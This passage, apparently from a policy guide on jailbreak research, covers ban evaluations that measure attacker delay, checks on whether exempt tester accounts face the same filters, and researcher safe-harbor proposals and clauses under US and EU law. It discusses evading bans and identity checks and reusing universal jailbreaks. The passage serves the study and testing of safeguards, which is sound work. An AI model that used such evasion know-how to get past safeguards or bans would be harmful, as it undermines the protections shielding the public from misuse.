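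The developer tests bans separately from the other safeguards and then combines the results. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that testing all the safeguards at once is often too difficult. In the main evaluation, red-teamers keep their accounts and take a time penalty for each would-be ban. To set the size of that penalty, a second red team tries to get past the identity checks in what the paper calls a ban evaluation. The developer needs to run the ban evaluation only once for a given set of checks, and existing studies may already provide the answer.

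These measurements go into a model of how much longer an attacker would need with the safeguards in place:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of harmful requests the attacker gets answered, Q is the number the attacker would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the time spent evading safeguards to get those r answers. The two p terms are the attacker's chances of success after a given amount of time, with safeguards (post) and without them (pre). The equation means an attacker who gets the same answers despite safeguards has the same chance of success, but reaches it later.

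Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker needs 60 answers and asks for three a day, which takes 20 days on an unprotected model. The attacker works ten hours a day and can reuse the jailbreak from the earlier example for all 60 requests. Evading the filters alone adds one day, for a total of 21. Evading both the filters and the bans adds 21 days, for a total of 41.

Whether those extra 20 days prevent any harm depends on how long attackers would keep trying. The developer asks experts to estimate this and combines their answers with the delay. The bans stop many attackers if most would give up within a month, but very few if most would persist for a year.

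The argument requires the developer not to overestimate how much delay bans cause. That is difficult because some of the best ways around an identity check are illegal. A red team can't buy stolen identities to test how well they work, so the developer has to adjust the result using expert judgment. OpenAI's bounty for ban-evasion flaws could provide some evidence, but not about methods that testers can't legally try.

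The model also assumes that AI affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. Bans also cost attackers money, and an attacker who hands over identity documents may fear arrest. Leaving out these effects probably understates how well bans work, which is a safer error in a safety case than overstating it.

Testing safeguards separately can miss how they strengthen each other. The hypothetical developer updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. A 10-hour attack might be over before the next update, while a 210-hour attack at ten hours a day would span about 20 updates. Adding 200 hours to the attack time doesn't account for the chance that some of those updates might break the jailbreak while the attacker is still developing it.

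Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, so its output isn't a reliable forecast of harm. Their method of counting bans is useful on its own, because a researcher can record would-be bans, estimate the time to replace an account and report the sum without estimating anyone's chance of building a weapon.

### Checking that an exempt account meets the same filters

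An exemption should switch off only suspensions, but it could easily change more. The provider might put the account on a list of trusted users who also get looser filters, which would make the measured jailbreak rate too high. The rate can also come out too low if the provider's systems continue to treat the account as suspicious.

The second error could happen with GPT-6 Astra, which has a stricter refusal boundary for higher-risk accounts. On those accounts, OpenAI (2026) rules out most of the dual-use cybersecurity help it normally allows and gives its monitoring systems more context. An exempt tester with 2,000 blocks on record could become subject to the stricter boundary, while an attacker who moved to a new account after every 20 blocks might never trigger it. The test would then make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

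The first step is to ask the provider in writing exactly what the exemption changes. The answer should cover the classifiers, the model's refusal boundary, the monitoring, any fallback and the account's risk rating. For most studies, the provider should keep the risk rating at a new user's level. If the study examines how the safeguards tighten over time, the rating should change as it normally would.

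The researcher can then send the same requests from the exempt account and an ordinary one, using the same product, model version and settings. It helps to alternate between the accounts so that an update during the session affects both. A short acceptance check needs only clear-cut requests, but this set should also include many borderline ones, because a small change in a filter's threshold will mostly affect those. It should also include a few longer conversations, because single requests won't show whether a monitor is checking more of the context.

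Chance alone will produce some differences between the two accounts. If the filters block 50 of 100 borderline requests on one account and 60 of 100 on the other, the gap could easily be luck. With 400 requests per account, the same 10-point gap would be much harder to explain by chance.

A provider may suspend an ordinary account before a researcher can send 400 borderline requests. If it suspends accounts after 20 blocked requests and the filters block half of them, the account will last for only about 40 requests. Spreading the requests over ten accounts would look like ban evasion. An outside researcher can therefore run only a small check, which might reveal that a filter is missing but probably not that its threshold is slightly different.

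The provider can make a fuller comparison by running the complete set of requests through both the exempt and ordinary configurations internally, where there is no account to ban, and giving the researcher the decision for each request. The researcher then has to trust the provider's description of the ordinary configuration, but can compare some of the results with those from the small outside check.

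The researcher should repeat both checks at the end of the study, since the exempt account will have collected many more flags by then. If the two accounts no longer get the same treatment, the researcher needs to find out when the difference began and report the later trials separately.

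## Proposals for a researcher safe harbor

UK AISI got its exempt accounts by agreement with the companies it tested. Most researchers have no such agreement and little prospect of getting one. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, and 22 co-authors proposed that AI companies instead make a public promise covering anyone who followed published rules. The promise would have a legal part, dealing with lawsuits, and a technical part, dealing with account suspensions.

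The idea came from software security and social media research. Many software companies already promised not to sue security researchers who followed certain rules, and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech center at Columbia University, had proposed similar protection for people who study social media. Longpre and colleagues thought AI companies had even more control over outside research than social media companies did. Most leading chatbots require an account and their answers aren't public, so the company controls who can study them.

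### Seven companies' policies in early 2024

Longpre and colleagues read the policies of seven companies and graded each one on access, legal protection and the fairness of its enforcement. The columns that matter most to a jailbreak researcher came out like this:

| Company and system | Security bug bounty | Legal safe harbor | Describes its enforcement | Explains its decisions | Offers appeals |
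|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Google, Gemini | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection, Inflection-1 | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Meta, Llama 2 | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Midjourney, Midjourney v6 | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Cohere, Command | No | Partly | No | No | No |

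No company earned full marks for a legal safe harbor, which required protecting research into both model behavior and ordinary security flaws, such as unauthorized access to accounts. Anthropic and Meta protected only security research, and each kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Cohere made no legal promise, but its usage policy allowed adversarial attacks if the tester immediately reported any prohibited output.

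Six of the seven companies, all except Cohere, had terms of service that prohibited much of the work in a jailbreak study. These terms generally let the company close an account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal.

The table's overall pattern is more reliable than any single cell. For example, Longpre and colleagues credit Google with a safe harbor and Anthropic with a bug bounty in the main text, but not in the table. The grades also describe what companies had published, which may differ from what they did. Longpre and colleagues say that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

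### What researchers reported

Evidence that these policies deterred anyone is weaker and comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. Some researchers waited for others to go first and then copied whatever had gone unpunished. Researchers had an incentive to choose milder attacks over more dangerous ones and to share findings only with close contacts. Many had the impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped an application to its researcher access program, and that applicants without connections might never hear back.

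Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is skewed because it consists of people who had decided to do safety research. It may understate the problem, since it leaves out anyone the rules had already scared away. But the participants also had an interest in looser rules, and the paper doesn't include a count of how many had changed a project or lost an account. The discussions are good evidence that working researchers worried about bans, but not of how common the worry was.

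In an October 2024 talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) added that researchers outside the best-known groups also feared that testing a company's systems would hurt their chances of getting a job there. Neither kind of safe harbor would do much to reduce that risk.

The paper reports suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with Midjourney suspending the most. It withholds most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check those cases. The exception is Reid Southen, an artist who published evidence with Gary Marcus that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Replacing suspended accounts can cost hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney also banned credit cards and email addresses,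 which made replacing accounts harder.

Southen is also one of the paper's 23 authors, so this is a first-hand account and not an independent finding. It shows that a company suspended someone who was publicly documenting a flaw, but because the case concerns copyright, it isn't evidence of how companies treat people who test safeguards against weapons or malware.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter that accompanied the paper. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes the letter, which asked for a legal safe harbor for good-faith research that follows established disclosure rules. It also asked companies to let independent reviewers judge researchers' applications for access, partly to prevent "counterproductive account suspensions". The signatures show wide support among people who do this work or care about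 it, but they don't show whether the protection would be safe.

### The legal promise

A company that adopts the legal safe harbor first publishes a vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets out what outsiders may test and how they should report what they find. In the version that Longpre and colleagues drafted, researchers have to:

- test only the systems that the policy covers
- report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days
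- avoid disrupting the service or harming its users
- stop testing if they come across other people's data, report it at once and delete their copies

In return, the company promises not to sue or threaten to sue. It treats the research as authorized under US computer-crime law and waives any terms of service that would forbid the work. If someone else takes the researcher to court, the company will say that the research was done in good faith.

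A legal safe harbor doesn't require researchers to apply in advance or need a reliable way to recognize them beforehand, because protection depends on their conduct, which is reviewed afterward if there is a dispute. Suppose two people send a model the same prompts and find the same jailbreak. One reports it to the company and waits 90 days before publishing, while the other sells it to a criminal group. The safe harbor covers only the first, even though their traffic looked identical.

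A safe harbor needs a fair judge of whether the researcher acted in good faith, because a company embarrassed by a report has an obvious reason to decide that they didn't. Longpre and colleagues therefore say the most important condition is that the company not have sole discretion over the question. Anthropic and Meta both had that discretion in 2024. Researchers would have to be able to justify their conduct in court, which is more neutral. But few doctoral students can afford to go to court, so most of the safe harbor's practical value probably lies in discouraging companies from threatening to sue.

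The protection covers civil claims but not criminal charges, a limit no company can remove. In some places, generating certain images is a crime whatever the purpose. The draft also assumes US law, and Longpre and colleagues leave other legal systems to future work.

### The technical promise

The technical safe harbor is worded more softly than the legal one, which says the company "will not" take legal action. The technical draft promises "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts engaged in good-faith research. It also commits the company not to limit research merely because the results might hurt its interests. In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the proposers extend the idea to other technical measures such as rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can send.

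Judging conduct afterward works badly for suspensions. A lawsuit takes months to prepare, and by then there is a record of what the researcher did with the findings. But an automated system may suspend an account after a few dozen blocked requests, before anyone knows whether the user will report the jailbreak or use it. The company therefore has to either identify the researcher before testing starts or reverse a mistaken suspension later. Longpre and colleagues propose a way to do each.

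#### Vetting by a university or nonprofit

A company can let trusted universities, nonprofits or government bodies approve researchers. Each organization gets its own API keys, decides which of its people may use them, and answers for any misuse that the company traces to those keys. The company can keep some control over access, but it no longer picks every tester.

Longpre and colleagues suggested starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US program through which AI companies already gave researchers credits to use their systems. They also pointed to a precedent at Meta, where the University of Michigan was the intermediary for researchers who wanted social media data. This precedent is useful for the paperwork but less so for risk, because reading data about posts differs from asking a model for prohibited help.

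#### An independent appeal

For companies that won't share decisions about access, the proposal is an appeals process with published criteria and outcomes visible to the research community, ideally with an outside reviewer. If the reviewer finds the work that led to the suspension was good-faith research, the company restores the account.

This keeps ordinary enforcement on during the study, but the researcher has to lose the account first.

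#### Pre-registration

An appendix to the paper outlines a system that combines the two routes. For example, a doctoral student might plan a three-month study of whether a chatbot's safeguards block requests for malicious software.

1. Before testing, the student files a form with the company. It gives the student's name and API key, proof of affiliation, the other investigators, the research focus, the timeline and the sensitive topics that will break the usage policy.
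2. The student's requests trip the company's filters. The company looks up the account among the registered studies. If it finds no form, it can suspend the account as usual.
3. If there is a form, the company considers whether the institution is a recognized one, whether the violations match the stated topics and dates, and whether the student has broken the disclosure policy, for instance by publishing a flaw without warning.
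4. If the answers are satisfactory, the company can exempt the account from enforcement. If it still has concerns, it can suspend the account and explain why to the student's supervisor or institution.
5. The student can appeal, ideally to an impartial reviewer. The company may ask the head of the department whether the institution stands by the work. The appendix gives 30 days as an example of a fair deadline.

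The student reports any jailbreaks through the same platform, which lets the company match each report to the registered study.

This is more workable than a bare claim to be a researcher. The student's form covers a request for ransomware in week six but not one about pathogens. But the protection is weaker than the name "safe harbor" suggests, since the company can still suspend a student who meets all three tests. A 30-day delay could also spoil the study, because the company may well have changed its classifiers by the time the student regains access.

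The legal safe harbor applies regardless of who the researcher is. In the appendix's sketch, however, the company first checks whether the researcher is affiliated with a recognized institution, which puts independent testers at a disadvantage even if they have a flawless record of reporting.

Registration can also distort the results, because the company learns in advance which account will attack which safeguards and could watch that account more closely or apply stricter filters to it. Registered accounts therefore need the same checks as exempt ones.

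### Attackers who pose as researchers

An attacker gains little by lying to get the protection of a legal safe harbor. People willing to build malware are unlikely to wait for the AI company to promise not to sue them, and if they do claim the protection, their later conduct will disqualify them. Longpre's answer that the conditions are verifiable and "do not protect malicious use" is convincing on the legal side.

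The argument is less convincing for exemptions from bans, because an attacker can use one immediately. In the previous section's invented example, bans accounted for 200 of the 210 hours it took to develop a jailbreak. An impostor with an exempt account would save those 200 hours, and a later finding of bad faith wouldn't undo that.

Pre-registration helps keep out malicious actors. Longpre and colleagues expect that asking an institution to vouch for the work would rule out the vast majority of them. That seems plausible for people who invent an affiliation, since a call to the department would expose them. But vouching wouldn't stop a real member of staff with an approved topic and bad intentions.

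An affiliation is also weak evidence of purpose. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes biology researchers who got around Anthropic's geographic restrictions and obscured what their work was for. Anthropic didn't know whether they were trying to develop a dangerous pathogen, but it cut off their access because of the concealment. A registration system could use the same criterion. People who hide their location and purpose can't fill in the form truthfully, which would give the company good reason to refuse them an exemption. An honest form on a dual-use topic would be harder to assess, because reviewers would have to judge the science.

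### The cost of vetting

A safe harbor needs staff to read the forms and hear the appeals. According to *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals, and overturned 42,000 bans, or roughly one for every ten appeals. In the second half of 2025, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about one for every thirty appeals.

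These totals cover every kind of user and violation, including breaches of the policy on supported regions, so they don't show how researchers fare. But a banned researcher's appeal joins a very long queue. At an assumed ten minutes each, reviewing 398,000 appeals would take about 66,000 hours of work over six months. A specialist would need much longer than ten minutes to decide whether a set of malware requests belongs to a sound study.

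Longpre and colleagues answer that outside organizations would share the work willingly, because their own researchers would gain access. Registration also reduces the work, since a company can automatically pull the few registered accounts out of the queue. This answer suits a university that wants to study bias in hiring advice and already has staff who can judge the plan. For biological or cyber research, the vetting organization needs reviewers who understand the danger, and it takes on responsibility for misuse under its keys. Many organizations would want money for that, and the proposal doesn't say who would pay.

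### Output that nobody can take back

A company that reviews a researcher's conduct afterward can close the account, but it can't take back the answers the researcher already has. This hardly matters in research on bias or copyright. If a model ranks invented job applicants by race, the ranking harms nobody while it stays in a research log. A tester who gets an image generator to reproduce a frame from a famous film has made one more copy of a picture millions of people have seen.

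Working attack code and usable instructions for making a pathogen more harmful are dangerous as soon as they exist, because even a well-meaning researcher could have a laptop stolen or share a folder carelessly. A leaked jailbreak would also be a hazard.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a policy memo that asked the US Congress to protect such work, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) reply that safety testing adds no risk. They argue that foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway, and that without outside testing nobody else would know about them. They add that keeping flaws secret has long since failed as a way of securing systems, and that safe harbors protect only research done under strict rules.

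The point about adversaries is strong when the adversary is a well-funded state, which can absorb the loss of accounts and hire experts. It is weaker for the novices that the biological safeguards are largely meant to stop. A novice may never develop a universal jailbreak alone, but could use one that leaked from a study.

The argument against secrecy also comes from ordinary software, where a patch usually removes the reported flaw for good. Jailbreaks have been harder to fix. UK AISI kept finding universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 after each round of fixes, and it expected more. Reporting a jailbreak still helps the company but doesn't eliminate the whole class of attack, so each additional person who can produce a jailbreak adds some risk.

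The claim of "no additional risk" is therefore too strong for biology and cybersecurity. The better argument for a safe harbor is that the added risk is worth taking because outside testers find failures the company missed. The original paper is more careful on this point than the memo. Longpre and colleagues say there that they need to engage more fully with counterarguments to their proposal, and that the trade-off between participation and misuse deserves more empirical study.

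The rules should probably vary by subject. For bias and copyright, a company could protect researchers first and examine their conduct only if a problem arose. For biology and cybersecurity, it could reasonably require approval before any exemption, along with a fixed list of requests and an agreed way of storing and deleting the answers. This would give up some of the proposed openness, but only in areas where a mistake could cause serious harm.

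### Intermediaries who favor insiders

Outside vetting is meant to stop companies from favoring researchers they know or like, but universities can have favorites too. Longpre and colleagues concede that their scheme would be severely limited if companies chose only a few partners or left out the more critical ones. They wanted NAIRR to help choose the network of partners, which would include universities outside the United States and nonprofits such as EleutherAI, which does open AI research.

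A wider network would reduce the problem but not remove it. An organization that is held responsible for misuse has a strong incentive to approve well-known staff with modest plans. A university lawyer would accept a bias audit more easily than a study that tries to get weapons instructions out of a chatbot, even if the chatbot's safeguards badly need testing. Vetting is therefore likely to be most restrictive in the high-risk areas where the case for requiring it is strongest.

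The proposal set out to help researchers without close ties to AI companies, but they are the most likely to lose out. According to Klyman and colleagues, much of the existing research comes from laboratories with direct connections to the companies they assess, and thousands of less connected researchers may be unwilling to take the legal or personal risk. A nonprofit could partly remedy this by vetting people with no institution, judging them by their past disclosures. An independent appeal would also help, provided the reviewer didn't treat a missing affiliation as a sign of bad faith.

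### What has changed since 2024

In late January 2024, after reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its legal safe harbor beyond security flaws to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues called this the closest thing to a full legal safe harbor among the seven companies, though they found its scope unclear. The policy did not promise researchers protection from account bans.

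After the paper appeared, Anthropic created a bug bounty for universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas. A bounty protects only its participants, under the program's terms.

A year after the first review, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. It reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere gave some protection beyond security research. Cohere's rule on stress testing was already in place in 2024. The paper reported no comparable protection from Google, Meta, Inflection or Midjourney.

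The 2024 review found no appeals process at Anthropic, but by 2026 any banned user could appeal, and the 42,000 reversals show that some appeals succeed. Anthropic describes the process as a review of its own decision and mentions neither an outside reviewer nor separate treatment for researchers, so it falls well short of the independent appeal in the proposal.

| Company | Position in the 2024 review | Later change on record |
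|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Legal safe harbor for security and some model safety research | None to the legal promise by February 2025; the widening came just before publication |
| Anthropic | Security research only, at its sole discretion; no appeals | Jailbreak bounty from 2024; appeals open to banned users |
| Cohere | Stress testing allowed if reported; no legal promise | None by February 2025 |
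| Google, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney | Security research at most | No wider protection by February 2025 |

Most of these entries are too old to rely on for a test in December 2026. Companies can change their terms at any time, so a researcher should read the version in force when testing starts and keep a dated copy.

#### The European code

The closest thing to the full proposal is a voluntary code that the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers of the most advanced models can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its text appears on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, and to take no "legal or technical retaliation" against the evaluators for testing or for publishing what they find.

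The evaluators must meet five conditions. They must not intentionally disrupt the service, unlawfully access or use confidential user data, use their access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety, or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure. The company can delay publication by no more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. That is about six weeks, less than half the usual 90 days in security research.

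On paper, this covers both lawsuits and suspensions. But it binds only companies that sign, and it protects evaluators whom the company has admitted under its own published criteria, so somebody testing from an ordinary account can't assume it applies. The public safety condition could also cause trouble for a biological jailbreak study, because the code doesn't explain when obtaining a dangerous answer in a controlled test becomes a significant risk.

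The code provides for access to the marketed version of the model and, where one exists, a version with the fewest safeguards. Because the code is written about models rather than complete systems, safeguard researchers may or may not also get the classifiers and monitoring that surround the marketed version in the product.

#### Promises that companies could make now

By the end of 2025, outside reviewers had begun to consider safe harbors when grading companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists a safe harbor among its 100 indicators, alongside bug bounties and disclosure policies. Because the index measures openness, a good mark on that indicator is a reason to read a company's policy but doesn't prove that the policy protects anyone.

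*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) treats safe harbors as still to be secured. It recommends protecting researchers from both legal liability and account suspensions, provided they disclose responsibly, don't misuse sensitive information and don't otherwise break the law. It also notes that companies can act without waiting for legislation, by using their websites to give explicit permission for testing, opening reporting channels for a wide range of harms and promising not to retaliate against people who find flaws. Ready-made wording is also available, such as the clause that the bug-bounty platform HackerOne issued in 2026.

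It is doubtful that many companies will adopt safe harbors voluntarily. Klyman and colleagues reported in 2024 that some companies supported the idea but many legal teams were wary of it. Several companies had indicated they wouldn't change their policies until a government made them. In their 2025 brief, Klyman and colleagues concluded that if companies didn't adopt safe harbors, lawmakers should require them, as the EU had already done for some independent research on social media.

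## Reading a safe-harbor clause and the law behind it

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard clause that any of its customers can adopt to protect jailbreak researchers instead of drafting their own. HackerOne has offered a similar clause, the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, for ordinary security research since 2022. That clause doesn't fit jailbreak studies well, because a chatbot can give prohibited advice without having a security flaw in the usual sense.

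### What the company promises

The clause, HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, has fewer than 400 words. A company that adopts it declares good-faith AI research to be "authorized activity" and makes three promises.

The company exempts the research from any term of service or usage policy that would interfere with it, but only "on a limited basis", which the clause doesn't define. The phrase probably means that the exemption covers only what the testing requires, so a student could ask a chatbot for malware without breaking the contract but couldn't use the malware on anyone. A company might also argue that 50,000 requests went beyond a limited exemption, so a researcher who plans an unusually large study should agree with the company on the number of requests beforehand.

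The company also promises not to "bring legal action against you or report you". The clause doesn't specify to whom, but it is most naturally read as including the police. This matters for biological research because OpenAI has said it may report egregious misuse to law enforcement. The promise also covers "bypassing technological measures" that protect the AI system, a phrase that closely resembles the wording of US copyright law.

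If somebody else sues the researcher, the company will take steps to make known that the research was done in good faith, provided the researcher asks and the company has the relevant information. The company doesn't promise a lawyer or money. A researcher who sends the company a study plan before testing gives it something specific to confirm later.

### What counts as good faith

To qualify, a researcher must be testing, evaluating, investigating or correcting a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". The work must follow a method designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. The researcher must also use the findings primarily to promote the security or safety of the AI system or its users.

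HackerOne adapted this from its definition of good-faith security research, and the changes mostly help people who study jailbreaks. The older definition covers only a "security flaw or vulnerability", while the AI definition's "unintended outcome" easily includes a chatbot writing something its developer trained it to refuse. The AI definition also drops the older requirement that access be "solely" for testing and related purposes, which should reassure a doctoral student who wants to use the work in a thesis as well as to improve safety.

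The AI definition is narrower in one respect, because it refers only to the tested system and its users, while under the older definition findings can benefit a whole class of devices or services. A comparison of six companies' safeguards might mainly help regulators and the public. Each company would probably accept that the work is also meant to help fix its own model, but it's worth stating that purpose in the study plan.

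The harm test concerns how the researcher designed the work, so one accident shouldn't automatically end the protection. A written plan for storing and deleting dangerous answers would be good evidence of careful design.

The clause also gives examples of conduct that may fall outside the definition:

- refusing to hand over findings unless the company pays
- causing unnecessary damage or taking sensitive data
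- reverse engineering, training or otherwise duplicating an AI system to create a competing product

The last example could apply to some safety researchers. Suppose a laboratory collects a chatbot's answers to jailbreak prompts and uses them to train a classifier, which it later sells. The laboratory hasn't duplicated the chatbot, but the chatbot's developer may sell a classifier too. Under the clause, researchers should ask before doing anything they think may be inconsistent with the definition, and that applies here.

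### What the clause leaves open

#### Timing

The clause protects research that is "reported to us while this program is active", but a long study may outlast the program. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic (2026) closed its vulnerability disclosure program to new submissions and directed researchers to its bug bounty. It still processed reports it had already received, but anyone still testing had to report under the bounty's rules.

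A researcher whose study finds no jailbreak has no flaw to report. They can easily deal with this problem by sending the company a short account of what they tried.

#### Scope

According to HackerOne, adopting a safe harbor doesn't change which systems a program covers, so a company could display the safe-harbor badge and still list jailbreaks as out of scope. The clause's general protection applies to any AI system the company owns or controls, but its promise about technological measures applies only to the system "in scope". A researcher whose target is out of scope could argue that the general protection is enough, but it would be safer to get the company's written confirmation before sending the first prompt.

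#### Accounts

The clause does not expressly guarantee that an account will stay open. A suspended researcher could argue that the company has waived the rule it is now enforcing, but too late to prevent an interruption. HackerOne's clause provides a legal safe harbor but not a technical one, in the terms of the 2024 proposal by Longpre and colleagues.

#### Disputes over good faith

The clause doesn't name who decides whether research was in good faith. HackerOne advises its customers not to decide this alone, to look to best practices and standards with the researcher if they can't agree, and not to withdraw protection retroactively. This advice is sensible, but it appears on an explanatory page rather than in the clause, and HackerOne adds that each customer is wholly responsible for its own program guidelines. A researcher could cite the advice in an argument with the company but couldn't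 be sure that a court would enforce it.

Anthropic and the security startup Cathedral had an argument of this kind in October 2026. *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports Cathedral's claim. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on *The Washington Post*, gives the fullest account of both positions. Working under Anthropic's bug bounty, Cathedral ran AI agents that reached salary details and internal messages through other companies' business software. Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the bounty's rules and of not accurately disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with best practice.

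Under the May 2026 version of the bounty policy, testers may go no further than is "minimally required" to prove a flaw, and Anthropic is still the sole judge of their good faith. Cathedral was testing corporate security, not a chatbot's safeguards, but a jailbreak researcher could face the same disagreement. One harmful answer may be enough to prove that a technique works once, but many more are needed to show that it is universal. The researcher and the company should agree on how many before testing starts.

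### Which developers have adopted it

HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor by default for new programs, but a company has to opt in to the AI version and can then turn it off only through HackerOne's staff. One reason to opt in is that, according to HackerOne, clear authorization may help a company distinguish a researcher's access from a data breach that privacy law would require it to report.

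HackerOne's launch announcement names Anthropic as a customer but names no adopters of the AI safe harbor. In HackerOne's record of Anthropic's bounty policy, dated May 7, 2026, the fields for the AI safe harbor and the Gold Standard Safe Harbor are both empty, although Anthropic's closed disclosure program had the Gold Standard protection.

An empty field is weaker evidence than an explicit no, and Anthropic may have changed its settings since May. The policy's text is firmer evidence for jailbreak researchers. It limits the bounty to flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code and puts jailbreaks out of scope, though it invites people to report them by email. Anthropic promises not to sue people who research and disclose "vulnerabilities" in accordance with the policy, but it's unclear whether that promise covers someone who emails a jailbreak report.

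CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* also names no adopters. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond to CyberScoop's request for comment, and the article describes both as controlling their security research programs more tightly. OpenAI, for instance, chooses members of its red-teaming network through an application process and decides which of them to use for each project.

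The best way to check whether a developer has adopted the clause is to look at its HackerOne program page, where adopters display a badge and the clause's text. If these are missing, a researcher should assume that the developer hasn't made these promises.

### One study under the clause

Suppose a developer has adopted the clause and lists jailbreaks as in scope. A doctoral student who has filed a study plan with the developer spends six weeks using its API to test whether one technique can get the chatbot to produce malware.

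| What happens | How the clause applies |
|---|---|
| The student sends 600 requests for malware | The developer waives the terms that forbid this, provided that 600 requests fit within its "limited" exemption |
| The developer's software suspends the account in week two | The developer hasn't promised to restore it |
| The student opens a second account without asking | Unclear, since the developer could say that the exemption never covered ban evasion |
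| The student runs the malware on a university server to see whether it works | The developer can't authorize this, because the server belongs to the university |
| The student tries the same technique on a rival's chatbot | No protection unless the rival has made its own promise |
| The student reports the jailbreak and publishes it the same day | The clause requires a report but sets no waiting period, so the program's disclosure rules decide |

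In week four, the student switches to a cloud company that resells access to the same model, because the university already has an account there. The developer still owns the model, but the cloud company runs the servers, sets its own terms of service and may add its own filters.

The developer's promise not to sue may still hold, since the student is testing the developer's own model. But under the clause, the developer can't authorize research on third-party AI systems, and its promise doesn't bind third parties. The cloud company could suspend the university's account, which would lock out everyone else who uses it, or sue the student for breaking its terms. If it sued, the developer could confirm that the student had acted in good faith, but that wouldn't stop the lawsuit.

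This limit is common in safe harbors. The code-hosting company GitHub warns researchers in its bug bounty's safe harbor, "We cannot bind any third party". Unless the student also gets written permission from the cloud company, they should go back to the developer's own API.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), passed in 1986, is the main US law against hacking. It criminalizes accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding the access one has been given, and it lets some victims sue for their losses. HackerOne's clause starts by calling the research "authorized" because it is hard to prove that access was unauthorized if the computer's owner permitted it.

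Even without a safe harbor, typing a jailbreak prompt into one's own account is weak grounds for a hacking claim. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. A jailbreak researcher with a valid account is using a service open to them, though in a way the usage policy forbids. Some risk remains because the Court didn't decide whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits or whether that requires a technical barrier.

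Opening a new account after a ban may be legally riskier than sending the prompts that led to it. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company had accessed Facebook's computers without authorization when it kept using them after Facebook told it in writing to stop. An AI company could make the same argument against a banned researcher who opens a new account.

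#### The Justice Department's charging policy

Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. This removes much of the fear of federal prosecution for people who look for ordinary software flaws. The policy guides only federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue and a state can still prosecute under its own computer-crime law. The department can also change the policy.

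It's also uncertain how much AI research counts as security research. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the department's wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says existing protections may not cover testing for problems such as discrimination, toxicity, inaccuracy and synthetic intimate images. A researcher who gets a chatbot to write ransomware can plausibly call the result a security problem. That would be harder to argue for a jailbreak that produces racist jokes, even if the technique were identical.

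HackerOne had asked the Justice Department to explain how the policy applies to AI. In 2024, according to the Center, the department was exploring protections for people who disclose AI flaws. When the clause launched in January 2026, Cohen still described industry action as important in the absence of further guidance.

### Section 1201 and the 2024 decision

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 creates a separate risk. Section 1201 prohibits circumventing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Congress had digital locks in mind, such as the encryption on a film disc, but a company could try to argue that a chatbot's filters are also a technological measure and that a jailbreak circumvents them.

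Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. One existing exemption covers good-faith security research. AI researchers asked for another to cover research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, including bias and other problems that aren't security flaws. The Justice Department and members of Congress wrote to the Office to support legal protection for AI research. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) considered the request as a separate class, under the heading of generative AI research.

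The Office turned it down in October 2024. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports the refusal, and anyone who stopped at the headline might conclude that jailbreak research had become riskier. The reasons for the decision were in fact helpful to researchers. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Office concluded that several common techniques don't by themselves violate section 1201:

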